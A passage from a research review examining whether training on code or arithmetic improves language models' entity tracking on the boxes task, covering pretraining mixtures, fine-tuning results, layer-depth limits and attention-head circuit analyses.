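In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest set of these experiments, with 64 pretraining runs on models of 470 million and 2.8 billion weights. In one experiment, they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% of the data.

Average accuracy on 11 tests of reasoning in English was highest at 25% code, where it was 3.4% above the model without code in relative terms. If the model without code scored about 49%, as the paper's text-only model with twice as much data did, the gain is less than two percentage points. Accuracy stayed up until 75% code and was 18.3% lower, again in relative terms, at 100%. Knowledge of facts was already 3.4% lower at 25% code and was 31% lower at 75%.

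None of the 11 tests measures entity tracking. They include choosing the right ending for a story and working out whom a pronoun refers to, tasks that a model can often do without following a series of changes.

The order of the data mattered more than the share of code. Aryabumi and colleagues compared four ways of training a 470-million-parameter model on 400 billion tokens. They then trained each model on a final "cooldown" of 40 billion tokens of higher-quality text, mathematics, code (8 billion tokens) and instructions. The table shows average accuracy on the reasoning tests.

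| Main training | Before cooldown (%) | After cooldown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 49.0 | 54.1 |
| Half code, half text throughout | 51.8 | 53.2 |
| Half code and half text, then 90% text | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| Code only, then 90% text | 53.3 | 52.1 |

Before the cooldown, the models that began with a lot of code and then moved to text score best. The paper's headline improvement of 8.2% over text-only training is the increase from 49.0 to 53.0. After the cooldown, in which every model received the same data, the text-only model is less than a point behind the best one and ahead of the other two, so nearly all of the benefit of code in the main training disappeared.

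The code in the cooldown may explain much of this. In a separate comparison, a cooldown without code did not improve reasoning, while one with 20% code improved it by 3.6%. A few billion tokens of code alongside good text may therefore raise scores on these tests as much as 200 billion in the main training. If the same were true of the boxes task, general models trained on a modest share of code would already have most of the benefit, and the large gains from additional code training in the released pairs would need a different explanation.

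The released pairs also use the opposite order, with general training first and code last.

### Why programs might teach tracking

Kim and Schuster's suggestion that code gives practice in following the values of variables is easier to assess with the whole Box 6 item written in Python:

```python
box = [["painting"], ["bell"], ["guitar"],
       ["egg", "mirror", "sheet"], ["chemical"],
       ["disk", "wire"], ["glass", "knife"]]

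box[6].remove("glass")
box[4].append("glass")
box[5].append("gift")
box[2].remove("guitar")
box[6].append("guitar")
box[4].append("milk")
box[3].remove("mirror")
box[3].remove("sheet")

print(box[6])   # ['knife', 'guitar']
```

Python numbers the items of a list from 0, so `box[6]` is Box 6. To predict the comment on the last line, a model has to combine the starting list with the two lines that change `box[6]` and ignore the six lines about other boxes. Completing "Box 6 contains" in English takes the same steps. During pretraining, a model that ignored the `remove` line would assign too much probability to "glass" in the comment, and training would adjust its weights.

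Program files seldom state their own output, though, so most of the training signal would have to come from lines that depend on a value without printing it. For example, a programmer is unlikely to remove the glass from `box[6]` a second time, and a test file may assert that the list has two items. How much ordinary source code rewards exact tracking is an open question.

The last-mention rule also works on this program, because each line names the object it affects. Much real code doesn't name its values. Two lines are enough to move everything in Box 2 to Box 6:

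```python
box[6] += box[2]
box[2] = []
```

Neither line lists what was in Box 2. Similarly, an assignment such as `a = b` gives `a` the value of `b` without stating that value. Ordinary code therefore resembles MoveContents more than it resembles the standard version of the boxes task. If code helps because it makes models track the values of variables, code models should have at least as large an advantage on MoveContents as on the standard version. Kim and colleagues tested their pairs only on the standard version, so this prediction has not been tested.

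### Rival explanations

Code may instead help because it gives models practice with rigid formats. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) makes this argument about small models that must write requests to other software in an exact notation. Braces, quotation marks and colons are common in code but rare in prose, and brackets in code nearly always balance. A model trained on a lot of code therefore assigns high probability to such sequences even without being shown an example.

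This account fits the bAbI result well but the boxes task less well. A boxes answer is a plain English list without braces, and Kim and colleagues forced every model to follow the answer format. Petty and colleagues' check of parentheses also shows that code can improve the content of an answer without improving its form. A looser version of the explanation is consistent with this evidence. Code files repeat the same layout many times with different values, as does a prompt with two solved box problems, so a code model may be better at working out what kind of answer the prompt calls for. If so, its advantage should shrink when the same events appear in a story.

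These experiments weaken the explanation that code helps only because it adds more training, at least for the tasks they cover. Scores on the harder COGS-vf questions improved with extra code but not with extra text, and bAbI scores rose with the share of code while the total amount of training data was held fixed. These results don't necessarily apply to the boxes task, where the gains appeared in much larger models trained on hundreds of billions of extra tokens.

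It is also possible that code is just one good source of procedural knowledge, along with other text that works through something step by step, such as recipes, worked solutions and assembly instructions. If so, other procedural text should help about as much as code, and code should help more when it sets out its steps more clearly.

Aryabumi and colleagues have some evidence on the last point. They started from a model trained only on code from the web, replaced part of the data with other material, and measured reasoning in English. Web markup such as Markdown and HTML, at 20% of the data, raised the score by a relative 2.8%. A mixture of programmers' discussions and notebooks, at 15%, raised it by 6.3%. Synthetic Python problems with formally verified solutions, at only 10%, raised it by 9%.

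The synthetic problems are the most explicitly procedural of the three, so this explanation predicts the ranking. But they are also the cleanest data, and the discussions may have helped just by providing English text to models that had seen hardly any.

### Training on synthetic procedures

A more direct test is to add procedurally generated exercises to the pretraining data. Rubin (2026) did this in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, though the aim was to improve programming. In all the main runs, 70% of the data was ordinary Python. The other 30% was a varying mixture of programming instructions with answers, 12 new synthetic tasks (some involving changes of state), and 15 standard ones. The standard tasks included tracing the value of a variable and three tasks from bAbI.

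Training a model more on a synthetic task often didn't make it noticeably better at that task. Rubin measured how much the error on each task fell as its share of the data grew, and found a detectable effect for 10 of the 12 new tasks but only 4 of the 15 standard ones. After a correction for the number of tasks tested, the effect remained detectable for 6 new tasks and 2 standard ones. A bAbI counting task was among those that showed a strong effect.

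Models pretrained with a limited share of code did best at programming. Each model received the same fine-tuning and was then scored by the percentage of 164 programming problems it solved at least once in 20 attempts.

| Synthetic tasks as a share of the varied data (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5 |
| 25 | 22.6 |
| 50 | 20.7 |
| 75 | 18.9 |
| 100 | 15.9 |

The rest of the varied data in these five runs consisted of programming instructions, and the synthetic tasks were the 12 new ones. A model trained on ordinary Python alone solved 16.5%. The best mixture beat the mixture without synthetic tasks by 3.1 points, or about five problems.

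This is modest evidence that practice with explicit procedures can carry over to a different kind of task. But the experiment tested whether the exercises help with programming, while the claim about the boxes task is that programming helps with something else. Every model was also trained mostly on code, so the experiment can't show what code adds to a model trained on text. Rubin's distinction between learning a task and transferring the skill applies in both directions, so a model can get better at tracing variables in programs without getting better at tracking objects in English.

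### What a direct test would take

A direct test would combine the additive setting and its text-only controls with the boxes task, including MoveContents. The main obstacle is scale, because clear gains from code on the prompted test appeared in models with at least 7 billion weights trained on trillions of tokens. Smaller or less trained models are likely to score at the floor whatever their training data.

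Muennighoff and colleagues use a standard estimate of training computation, which is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. By that formula, training one of Petty and colleagues' models on 132 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Training a model like Llama 2 13B on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²³, roughly 500 times as many, and a controlled study needs several such models.

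Two other options would take less compute. Researchers could take one existing general model and train copies of it further on equal amounts of code, mathematics and ordinary text. This would supply the control missing from the released pairs without training a model from scratch. They could also keep the models small and use an easier test. Drożdż and Heilbron report that some models with under a billion weights can track entities in short stories, so a story version of the task might show differences between mixtures in models small enough to train with five seeds per mixture.

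## Fine-tuning on the task and on arithmetic

Kim and Schuster fine-tuned T5-base on the boxes task to test whether a model of that size could learn it from solved examples. Flan-T5 base, an instruction-tuned version of the same small model, had failed the task when prompted. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, and training and testing T5-base took about three hours in total on one graphics card.

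They trained the model for one pass over the examples, in batches of eight, and each example asked about a single box. More passes improved accuracy on the development set only a little and sometimes lowered it. To find out what the model had learned, they repeated the experiment with training sets that lacked something the test contained.

| Version | Training examples | Missing from training | Result on the test |
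|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 90,090 | the test's opening layouts | near-perfect |
| Vocab | 90,090 | all of the test's objects | slightly lower |
| NumOps | 20,790 | texts with more than two operations | over 45% even on longer sequences |
| AltForms | 90,090 | the test's objects and phrasings | much lower, but above the random baseline |
| AltForms and NumOps combined | 20,790 | both of the above | no better than the random baseline |
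| AmbiRef | 90,090 | the test's opening layouts | slightly lower |
| MoveContents | 90,090 | the test's opening layouts | slightly lower |

The near-perfect result in the first row shows that a network the size of Flan-T5 base can do the task, so size doesn't explain why Flan-T5 base failed. The result doesn't show how T5 does the task, because T5 could easily have learned the last-mention rule from 90,090 solved examples, and that rule answers every question in that version.

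The fine-tuned T5's accuracy depends little on which objects the texts mention. In the Vocab version, T5 was trained on texts about things like a pomelo, a furby and a Flav-R-Straw, then tested on texts with the ordinary nouns. It lost little accuracy, so it must have learned to handle whatever noun appears in a given place in a sentence.

### Longer texts and different wording

The NumOps result is harder to interpret than it looks because the training set was smaller as well as simpler. Each scenario gave 21 training questions, one for each of the seven boxes after zero, one and two operations. One operation changes at most two boxes and two operations change at most four, so at most 6 of the 21 questions were about a box that had changed. That makes at most 5,940 non-trivial examples across 990 scenarios. Accuracy above 45% on the longer sequences is fairly strong after so little training.

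The drop from the base version could come from the missing long texts or from having less than a quarter as many examples. The short texts contain only two operations, so the same object seldom moves twice, and T5 had little opportunity to learn that a later operation overrides an earlier one. Training on 20,790 questions drawn from longer texts would separate these explanations.

Changing the wording of the training texts lowered T5's accuracy more. In AltForms, these texts described the same events in other words, and accuracy on the standard wording dropped substantially. Given the Vocab result, the unfamiliar objects can't be the main reason, so the drop must come mostly from the new verbs, the use of lettered containers instead of numbered boxes, or the different layout of the opening description.

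Text-davinci-003 lost only a little accuracy when its demonstrations used the AltForms wording. But its prompt contained just two solved examples, and its weights didn't change. Fine-tuning adjusted T5's weights on tens of thousands of examples that all used the same few sentence patterns, and much of what it learned was apparently specific to those patterns. Some of it carried over, since accuracy stayed above the random baseline. When Kim and Schuster also limited the training texts to two operations, T5 no longer beat that baseline.

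For AmbiRef and MoveContents, the training and test texts had the same form, so T5 had direct practice with ambiguous names and unnamed objects. It still made mistakes, almost all of them on questions that depended on interpreting one of those operations, where the last-mention rule can fail. The errors fit a model that has learned something like the rule and only partly learned to infer what a box held earlier. The overall loss was slight, but the average includes all the questions that don't involve the difficult operations, so it doesn't show that T5 handled those operations well.

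Kim and Schuster leave open how far training on the boxes task would help with more natural texts. The AltForms result is a reason for doubt, since T5 lost much of its accuracy when only the wording changed and the texts still described objects in containers.

### What pretraining on text contributed

Kim and Schuster also trained a T5 with random initial weights on the same examples. Its accuracy was considerably lower because it almost always answered that the box was empty. This is probably the best guess for a model that has learned nothing from the text, because "empty" is correct for every box with nothing in it, while any particular set of contents is rare when there are 100 possible objects.

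T5's pretraining, mainly on text, therefore gave it something that one pass through the boxes data did not. This may have been partial knowledge of how to track entities, or something more basic, such as the meanings of "remove" and "into" and the ability to copy a noun from earlier in a text. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, but it does show that a model pretrained mainly on text can learn the standard task from examples.

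The fine-tuning results are less informative about code, because Kim and Schuster didn't fine-tune a code-trained model of the same size as T5. Such a model could hardly have beaten T5 on the base version, but the AltForms and NumOps versions leave plenty of room for improvement. If training on code teaches tracking in a general form, a code-trained model should lose less accuracy than T5 when the wording changes.

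Transformers can learn the task without pretraining. Fagnou and colleagues trained much smaller transformers, with 6 to 16 million weights, on boxes texts. These models used GPT-2's architecture but had a vocabulary of about 130 tokens, compared with GPT-2's 50,257, so they were evidently trained from scratch. The best ones learned to list the contents of every box with high accuracy.

Fagnou and colleagues trained their small models for 25,000 steps on 256 texts at a time, or 6.4 million texts including repeats, and each text in the version closest to the original has seven boxes to fill in. T5 was fine-tuned on 90,090 questions about one box each, so the small models were trained on roughly 500 times as many boxes. They also had only about 130 tokens to learn. Pretraining on text seems to have made the task learnable from few examples, rather than giving T5 an ability that networks can't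 acquire without it.

### How the number of layers limits tracking

Fagnou and colleagues prove that a chain of dependent states needs at least ⌈log₂(depth + 1)⌉ attention layers. Their argument works like following a linked list, where each cell stores only the address of the next one.

Suppose the contents of a box have passed through a chain of eight states. At the start, the model's activations for each state contain only that state and a pointer to the one before it. The first attention layer follows the pointer, so each position now covers two states. In the second layer, a position can read from one two steps away, which also covers two states by now, and together they cover four. The third layer brings this to eight. After L layers, a position covers 2^L states, which are connected by 2^L − 1 links. Covering a chain of a given depth therefore requires

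2^L − 1 ≥ depth, or L ≥ log₂(depth + 1).

A program that follows the chain one link at a time needs one step per link. A transformer needs fewer steps because it processes all positions in parallel.

The argument assumes that a layer can reach only the state that a pointer leads to. Fagnou and colleagues acknowledge that an attention layer could instead gather information about the whole text at once and leave the rest of the network to process it. They argue that this is never the best solution unless the model is far larger than the task requires, and they saw no sign of it in their small models. Large language models might well be large enough, so the bound is less certain for them.

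### An attention layer that follows whole chains

They then changed the attention layer so that it could follow a chain of any length in one step. In an ordinary layer, a matrix A records how much each position draws on each earlier one, a matrix V holds the information available at each position, and the output is Y = AV. If A links each state to the previous one, then A² links it to the state two steps back, A³ to the state three steps back, and so on. The new layer, which they call ChaCAL, adds up all of these:

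Y = (1 − γ)(A + γA² + γ²A³ + …)V = (1 − γ)A(I − γA)⁻¹V.

Here I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number, at least 0 and less than 1, that gives longer paths less weight. With γ = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary attention. At γ = 0.9, the value used in the experiments, a direct link has a weight of 0.1 and a path of 15 links has a weight of about 0.023 (0.1 × 0.9¹⁴). Since no position can draw on later ones, the output is the solution of a triangular system of equations, which a computer can solve quickly without computing each power of A separately.

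One ChaCAL layer reached 100% accuracy on the puzzle with chains of up to 15 links, while an ordinary transformer needed four to five layers. For the boxes task, Fagnou and colleagues used an ordinary layer to extract the meaning of each sentence, followed by a ChaCAL layer.

They used two versions of the boxes data. The "default" version has 32 operations per text and names most of the objects that move. In the "advanced" version, every move has the form "Move the contents of Box B to Box F", and only half of the boxes hold anything. These texts have 1 to 31 operations, and shorter texts are more common. The table shows the percentage of answers in which every box is right.

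| Model | Relative training time | Default | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2 layers | 1.00 | 45.1 | 58.8 |
| Ordinary, 3 layers | 1.46 | 65.3 | 84.8 |
| Ordinary, 4 layers | 1.90 | 83.7 | 94.3 |
| Ordinary, 5 layers | 2.37 | 84.6 | 97.0 |
| ChaCAL, 2 layers | 1.36 | 70.6 | 99.1 |

On the advanced version, the two-layer ChaCAL model beat an ordinary five-layer transformer and trained in little more than half the time. On the default version, it beat ordinary models with two or three layers but not those with four or five. Fagnou and colleagues suspect that a layer that follows chains helps little on the default version, because most of the sentences name the objects. This agrees with the last-mention rule, which doesn't involve following a chain. Results on the default version varied between runs by 14 points for ChaCAL and 19 for the ordinary three-layer model.

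The lower scores on the default version don't mean that it requires more tracking. Its texts always have 32 operations, while about half of the advanced texts should have six or fewer if their lengths follow the stated distribution. Requiring every box to be right also lowers the scores. If errors were independent, 84.6% on texts with seven boxes would correspond to nearly 98% on single boxes, not far from T5's results on the base version.

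In one published example of the advanced version, the television starts in Box A, the cigarette in Box B, the machine in Box C and the cream in Box H. After 13 operations, they are in Boxes C, E, D and F respectively. No operation names any of the four, so the last-mention rule would give each object's starting box, which is wrong for all four. A model that scores 97% on such texts has learned to follow objects through a series of moves that don't name them.

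The same example shows that the theorem matches the results less closely than Fagnou and colleagues suggest. They note that 31 operations require log₂(32) = 5 layers and that ordinary models need five layers for a nearly perfect score. But a text with 31 operations rarely contains a chain of 31, because the operations are spread over eight boxes. The example has 13 operations, and its longest chain, the television's, has five. Someone puts a coat in the television's box, takes the coat out, and then moves the contents to Box D, to Box G and finally to Box C. For a chain of five, the formula gives three layers. The fourth and fifth layers may therefore help for other reasons, such as giving the model more capacity to interpret the sentences.

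The new layer did not help on ordinary text. Fagnou and colleagues put it into GPT-2 and fine-tuned the model on web pages. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 21.46, compared with 20.15 for GPT-2 fine-tuned with its original attention. The comparison favored the original attention because GPT-2 had been pretrained with it.

These experiments show that a small network can learn to track unnamed objects with enough training on the task, even without pretraining on code or anything else. But the test texts came from the same generator as the training texts, with the same wording and objects. Fagnou and colleagues didn't test their models on other phrasings, where T5 lost most of its accuracy.

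### Fine-tuning on arithmetic

Fine-tuning a model on something other than boxes can show whether skills transfer between kinds of training, as the claim about code assumes. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) report in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* that fine-tuning a model on arithmetic made it better at finding objects in boxes.

Prakash and colleagues use a version of the task with no operations. A text lists seven boxes with one object each, for example "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model has to continue with "apple". This tests binding, the link between an object and its box before any change. They call it entity tracking, but it leaves out the changes of state that the term refers to in this report.

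They put the object before the box to prevent verbatim copying, as Tang and colleagues later did. The model has to find the box's label and then look back for the object paired with it.

The study compares Llama 7B, an early general model from Meta, with three models fine-tuned from it, either by others or by the researchers themselves. Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations shared by users. Goat was fine-tuned on artificially generated arithmetic using LoRA, which saves computation by adding a small number of new weights instead of changing all the existing ones. FLoat was fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data without LoRA. Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

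Llama 7B got 66% of 500 questions right and Vicuna, which was fine-tuned on conversations, got 67%. Goat and FLoat, which were fine-tuned on arithmetic, both got 82%. A difference of 16 points on 500 questions is much too large to be chance. Additional training alone can't explain it either, because training on conversations hardly helped Vicuna. The study doesn't explain what arithmetic has in common with finding an object in a box. Arithmetic training may help because calculating with long numbers requires picking out the right digit by its place, which resembles what the model does with boxes.

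### The circuit that finds the object

Prakash and colleagues next looked for the parts of Llama 7B that do the task. Each attention layer contains many heads, which copy information from some positions in the text to others. A circuit is a small set of heads that can do a task on its own. To test a circuit, researchers replace the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over many texts, which removes the information specific to the current text. They then check whether the model still answers correctly.

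They found the heads using path patching. They ran the model on a boxes text and on another with different objects, labels and question. Then they inserted one head's output from the second run into the first, along a single route through the network. If this made the right answer much less probable, the route mattered. They started with the heads that directly affect the answer, then looked for heads that affect those, and continued backward. Removing heads that contributed little reduced the circuit from 90 heads to 72, out of about a thousand in the model. A few heads are counted more than once because they belong to more than one group.

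The circuit has four groups. The table lists them in the order in which information flows, using the apple as the example.

| Group | Heads | Position in the text | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | "F" in "The apple is in box F" | collect information about this part of the text |
| Position detectors | 20 | "F" in "Box F contains the" | pick up the position of the matching object |
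| Position transmitters | 7 | the final "the" | bring that position to the end of the text |
| Value fetchers | 40 | the final "the" | look at the object in that position and copy it |

Surprisingly, the middle two groups pass on a position rather than the box's label or the object's name. One experiment shows this with two short texts. In the first, the document is in Box X, the pot is in Box Y and the cross is in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. In the second, the book, the cup and the computer are in Boxes A, B and C, and the question is about Box C. The researchers copied the outputs of selected heads from the second text into the first.

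If those heads carried the object, the model should answer "computer". If they carried the label, it should look for Box C, which the first text doesn't have. For most of the position detectors and transmitters, the result fitted a third possibility, that the model answers "cross", the object in third place in its own text. The value fetchers carried the object. The structure readers didn't respond clearly to any of the tests, so their name describes only where they attend.

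"Position" here seems to mean something like "the third object-and-box pair". In further tests, the transplant gave the expected object in 34–38% of cases when the researchers added irrelevant words to the second text. This dropped to 25% when they added another object and box at the start, and to 20% when they mentioned three extra boxes before the relevant one. The model may be counting pairs from the beginning. But the transplant failed in most cases even when only irrelevant words were added, and it worked only 18% of the time when the researchers wrote that an object was *not* in the box. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the link between object and box matters too, and that their account of position is incomplete.

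A later study found that the group labels don't fit every head. The study, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), used the circuit as one of six to test whether an AI system could reproduce human researchers' explanations. The system's description of some value fetchers differed from the published one, so the researchers, who include four of the original paper's five authors, checked all 40 on 500 texts.

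The four roles summarize the circuit reasonably well, but they don't accurately describe every head. A value fetcher, for example, should attend mainly to the correct object, not promote a wrong one, and make the correct answer more probable, but several heads did not consistently do this. Still, when Haklay and colleagues swapped weights between pairs of heads, heads in the same group were more interchangeable than heads in different groups. The published grouping scored 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.24 for random groups.

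### The same circuit after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on arithmetic could have created a new way of finding objects or improved the old one. To find out which, Prakash and colleagues tested the same 72 heads that make up Llama's circuit in each of the other models. Randomly chosen circuits of the same size got almost nothing right in any model.

| Model | Whole model (%) | Llama's circuit only (%) | Share of accuracy kept |
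|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 66 | 66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna 7B | 67 | 65 | 0.97 |
| Goat 7B | 82 | 73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat 7B | 82 | 72 | 0.88 |

The same heads work in all four models, and in the two arithmetic models these heads alone do better than the whole Llama model. Goat gains 16 points over Llama. Seven of those points remain when only Llama's circuit is active, and the other 9 depend on heads outside it.

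Prakash and colleagues then searched Goat and FLoat separately and found a circuit of 175 heads in each. They describe these circuits as approximately containing Llama's, and they count 54 of Llama's 72 heads, or three quarters, in each. Most of the missing heads are value fetchers. The heads in the larger circuits divide into the same four roles, so the researchers found no sign of a new method.

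The difference in size is weaker evidence that fine-tuning added components. Path patching ranks heads by importance but doesn't set a cutoff, and the researchers started with 90 heads for Llama and 200 for each of the arithmetic models. Part of the difference between 72 and 175 therefore comes from these starting numbers.

The original Llama's accuracy rose from 66% to 77% without fine-tuning when only the 175 heads in Goat's circuit were active. Some of the disabled heads must have been interfering with the right answer, as Prakash and colleagues suspect. Keeping only FLoat's circuit raised accuracy to just 69%, so the effect depends on which heads remain. Llama 7B evidently already had much of the ability that arithmetic training brought out, and the training may have helped partly by reducing this interference.

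In a last experiment, Prakash and colleagues tried to locate the source of the improvement. They gave the same text to Llama and to a fine-tuned model, then replaced the outputs of one group of heads in Llama with those from the fine-tuned model. Replacing the value fetchers' outputs brought Llama up to the accuracy of Goat or FLoat. Replacing the position transmitters' outputs also helped substantially.

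The value fetchers' result doesn't show where in the fine-tuned model the improvement arose. These heads come last in the circuit and carry the answer, so their outputs will improve Llama whenever the fine-tuned model has found the right object. The transmitters' result is more informative because these heads carry the position before the model has looked up the object. Arithmetic training must therefore have improved the information about where to look. Both results also show that the fine-tuned models still represent this information in a form that Llama's other parts can use, which would be unlikely if fine-tuning had built a new mechanism.

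### FLoat on the full boxes task

Prakash and colleagues present the gain from arithmetic as consistent with Kim and Schuster's finding about code, as if structured training data in general improved entity tracking. Kim and colleagues checked this by giving Llama 7B and FLoat the standard boxes task, with operations and two demonstrations.

| Questions | Llama 7B (%) | FLoat 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
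| Untouched boxes | 97.93 | 89.33 |
| Non-trivial cases | 4.34 | 5.85 |
| All | 28.67 | 27.55 |

FLoat scores 1.5 points higher than the other model on the non-trivial cases, but neither beats the random baseline. It got about 56 more of the 3,709 non-trivial cases right and about 112 fewer of the 1,303 questions about untouched boxes. FLoat may have gained on the non-trivial cases only because it copied the opening description less consistently and was occasionally right as a result.

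The two studies are consistent because the skill that improved in the first is of little use in the second. Even if arithmetic training had made FLoat perfect at finding which object the opening description places in a box, it would still give the original contents for a changed box, and that answer is usually wrong. To benefit from better binding, a model must also apply the operations, and Llama 7B showed almost no ability to do that before or after the arithmetic training. Whether models use the same kind of circuit when operations change the boxes is covered in the next section.

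On untouched boxes, FLoat scored 16 points higher than Llama in the test without operations but almost 9 points lower in the full task. The wording probably explains much of this reversal. In the full task, Llama can score 98% by repeating phrases from the opening description. When the object came before the box, its accuracy was only 66%, which is a better measure of how well it links objects to boxes.

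The full task also requires the model to list the contents of all seven boxes, some of which hold several objects, in a set format. Constrained decoding kept the output in that format, but FLoat's narrow training on arithmetic may have made it worse at using the demonstrations. OpenMathMistral, another model tuned on mathematics in instruction form, also lost accuracy on untouched boxes.

The retest therefore removes the main evidence that training on arithmetic improves entity tracking, but doesn't rule it out. Llama 7B was too weak at the full task for better binding to make a visible difference. Llama 2 70B, which got about half of the non-trivial cases right without additional code training, would be a better model to fine-tune on the same arithmetic data. A simpler check would be to add a single operation to Prakash and colleagues' texts and see how much of FLoat's 16-point lead remains.

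## How models compute the contents of a box

Prakash and colleagues showed that Llama 7B finds an object that hasn't moved by passing along the object's position in the text. Ordinary boxes questions also involve operations, and Tang and colleagues studied how models process these. They worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B. Because their methods take a lot of computation, they checked some results on the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. They also used Llama-3.1-70B, which handles several operations more reliably. They gave all three models a bare completion prompt without demonstrations.

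In one example text, Box 0 starts with the apple, Box 1 with the peach, and Box 2 with the clock and the jar. The television, the brain, the book and the pin are in Boxes 3 to 6. Someone puts the watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2 and moves the apple to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the right answer is the peach, the watch and the apple.

A model could keep a record of all seven boxes, update it after each sentence, and read the answer from it at the end. It could also wait until the question names Box 1 and then collect the facts about that box. Both methods give the same answer here, so finding out which one a model uses requires looking inside it.

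### What probes find at the last word

Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the final "the", the last token before the answer. A linear probe multiplies the activations by fixed weights, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total. For each layer, they trained three sets of 100 probes, with one probe per possible object in each set.

| Set of probes | What each probe has to determine | Possible answers | Right answer for the watch |
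|---|---|---|---|
| Location | where the object is | one of seven boxes, or no box | Box 1 |
| Queried box | whether the object is in the box the question names | yes or no | yes |
| Mention | whether the text mentions the object | yes or no | yes |

The location probes should work for all the objects if the model keeps a record of every box at this point. In CodeLlama, they got less than 30% of the mentioned objects right, where chance was about 12%. The queried-box probes reached nearly 90%, and the mention probes also did well. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast. The activations therefore contain information about which objects the text mentions and which are in the queried box, but little that a linear probe can use to locate the other objects.

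The figure of 90% is less impressive than it looks, because a probe that always answered "no" would do almost as well on many questions. For example, Box 3 holds only the television, so eight of the nine objects mentioned in the text are elsewhere, and "no" would be right 89% of the time. Such questions are common because most boxes in this dataset start with one object.

According to more informative figures in an appendix, the queried-box probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box (recall), and 57% of the objects they identified as being in the box were there (precision). This is much better than guessing, since the box usually holds only one or two of the 100 possible objects, but it is far from a complete account of the contents.

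If the activations encoded only the contents of Box 3, the location probes would place the television correctly and get about one of the other eight objects right by chance, for an accuracy of about 22% (two out of nine). An accuracy below 30% therefore suggests that the activations contain little information about the other boxes.

The models seem to compute the contents of the queried box only at the end of the prompt. The probes had 36% recall and 9% precision at the box number in the question, two words before the final "the". Tang and colleagues also probed the box number in each operation sentence to see whether it encoded the box's contents up to that point. Recall and precision there were 29% and 13% for CodeLlama, and 51% and 15% for Llama.

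This last test is weak because they ran it only on the final layer. Later words draw on earlier words through the attention layers, none of which uses the final layer's output. An updated list of contents would therefore be more useful in a middle layer. In another experiment, which partly fills this gap, Tang and colleagues trained probes at the box number in each sentence to classify every object mentioned so far as present in a given box, removed from it or never there. These probes did little better than chance (33%).

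A model could still apply the operations in order without keeping a record of every box, by handling them one at a time in successive layers at the final word. Box 1 held the peach, then the peach and the watch, then all three objects. If the model worked this way, a probe for the oldest contents should work best in an earlier layer than a probe for the final contents. Tang and colleagues trained probes for each earlier state, using questions that the model answered correctly, and found no such order. The probes read the earlier states in about the same layers as the final one, but less accurately. They should have some success even if the model never represents the earlier states, because those states share most of their objects with the final one.

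From these results, they conclude that the models gather the relevant facts in parallel once the question names a box.

### Models that do combine changes

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found a different method in models trained specifically to follow changes. Their task starts with three or five objects in a row. Each step rearranges them, and the model then has to give the new order. In most of the experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, on about 900,000 sequences of 100 steps each.

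The trained models combined neighboring steps into larger ones. For example, swapping the first two of three objects turns ABC into BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Together, the two swaps amount to a single rearrangement that sends the first object to the end. For four steps a, b, c and d, one layer can combine a with b and c with d, and the next can combine the two results:

abcd = (ab)(cd).

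Each layer doubles the number of steps an activation can summarize, as in Fagnou and colleagues' argument about chains, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps (2⁷ = 128). The accuracy of probes for the current order rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as this method predicts.

Some of the models also used a partial shortcut. They first computed whether the rearrangements so far amounted to an even or odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then combined steps to find the correct order among those left. These models generally did worse on longer sequences than models without the shortcut, and both kinds lost accuracy steeply once the sequences were much longer than those in training.

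Tang and colleagues think their models behave differently mainly because the boxes texts name the objects in every operation. This is also why the last-mention rule works, so a model has little need to combine operations. The training probably matters too. Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models to output the order after every step, so those models couldn't delay computing it until a question was asked. They leave open whether language models use the same method for situations described in ordinary language.

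Their study also shows that a linear probe can miss information present in a model's activations. In some of their models, a probe could read off the exact order of the objects but not whether that order was an even or odd number of swaps from the start, even though the first determines the second. A linear probe can separate even from odd orders only if a flat boundary divides the two groups of activations. If the six possible orders of three objects lay on a ring with even and odd ones alternating, no straight line would separate them.

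The failure of the location probes in the boxes study therefore shows only that a linear probe couldn't read a record of the boxes from the models' representation of the final word. The models may still have had one in another form or at another position. A more powerful probe might find more, but it might also compute the locations itself from information about the individual sentences, so its success would be weak evidence of what the model had computed.

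### Adding an object

To study "put", Tang and colleagues used questions about a box that holds one object from the opening description and another added by a later sentence. They used path patching, as in the earlier study of Llama 7B, to trace the attention heads that help the model name each object. The circuits for the two objects have the same four groups of heads. The table gives the number of heads in each group in CodeLlama, in the order information flows through them.

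| What the heads do | For the object in the opening | For the added object |
|---|---|---|
| Link the object to its box in the sentence that places it there | 10 | 21 |
| Pick up the object's position at the box number in the question | 25 | 40 |
| Pass that position to the final word | 26 | 20 |
| Find the object in that position and copy it | 45 | 37 |

The two circuits share many heads in the last two groups but few in the first two. However, the heads that link objects to boxes function similarly in both circuits. When the researchers swapped one group at a time between the circuits, accuracy was highest after swapping this group. CodeLlama seems to use the same method for both kinds of sentence, with partly different heads.

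One experiment shows that the model passes along positions for added objects too. It uses two texts, both of which ask about Box 1.

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| First object in the opening | apple, in Box 1 | cake, in Box 3 |
| Second object in the opening | jade, in Box 2 | orange, in Box 1 |
| First "put" | map, into Box 3 | pear, into Box 1 |
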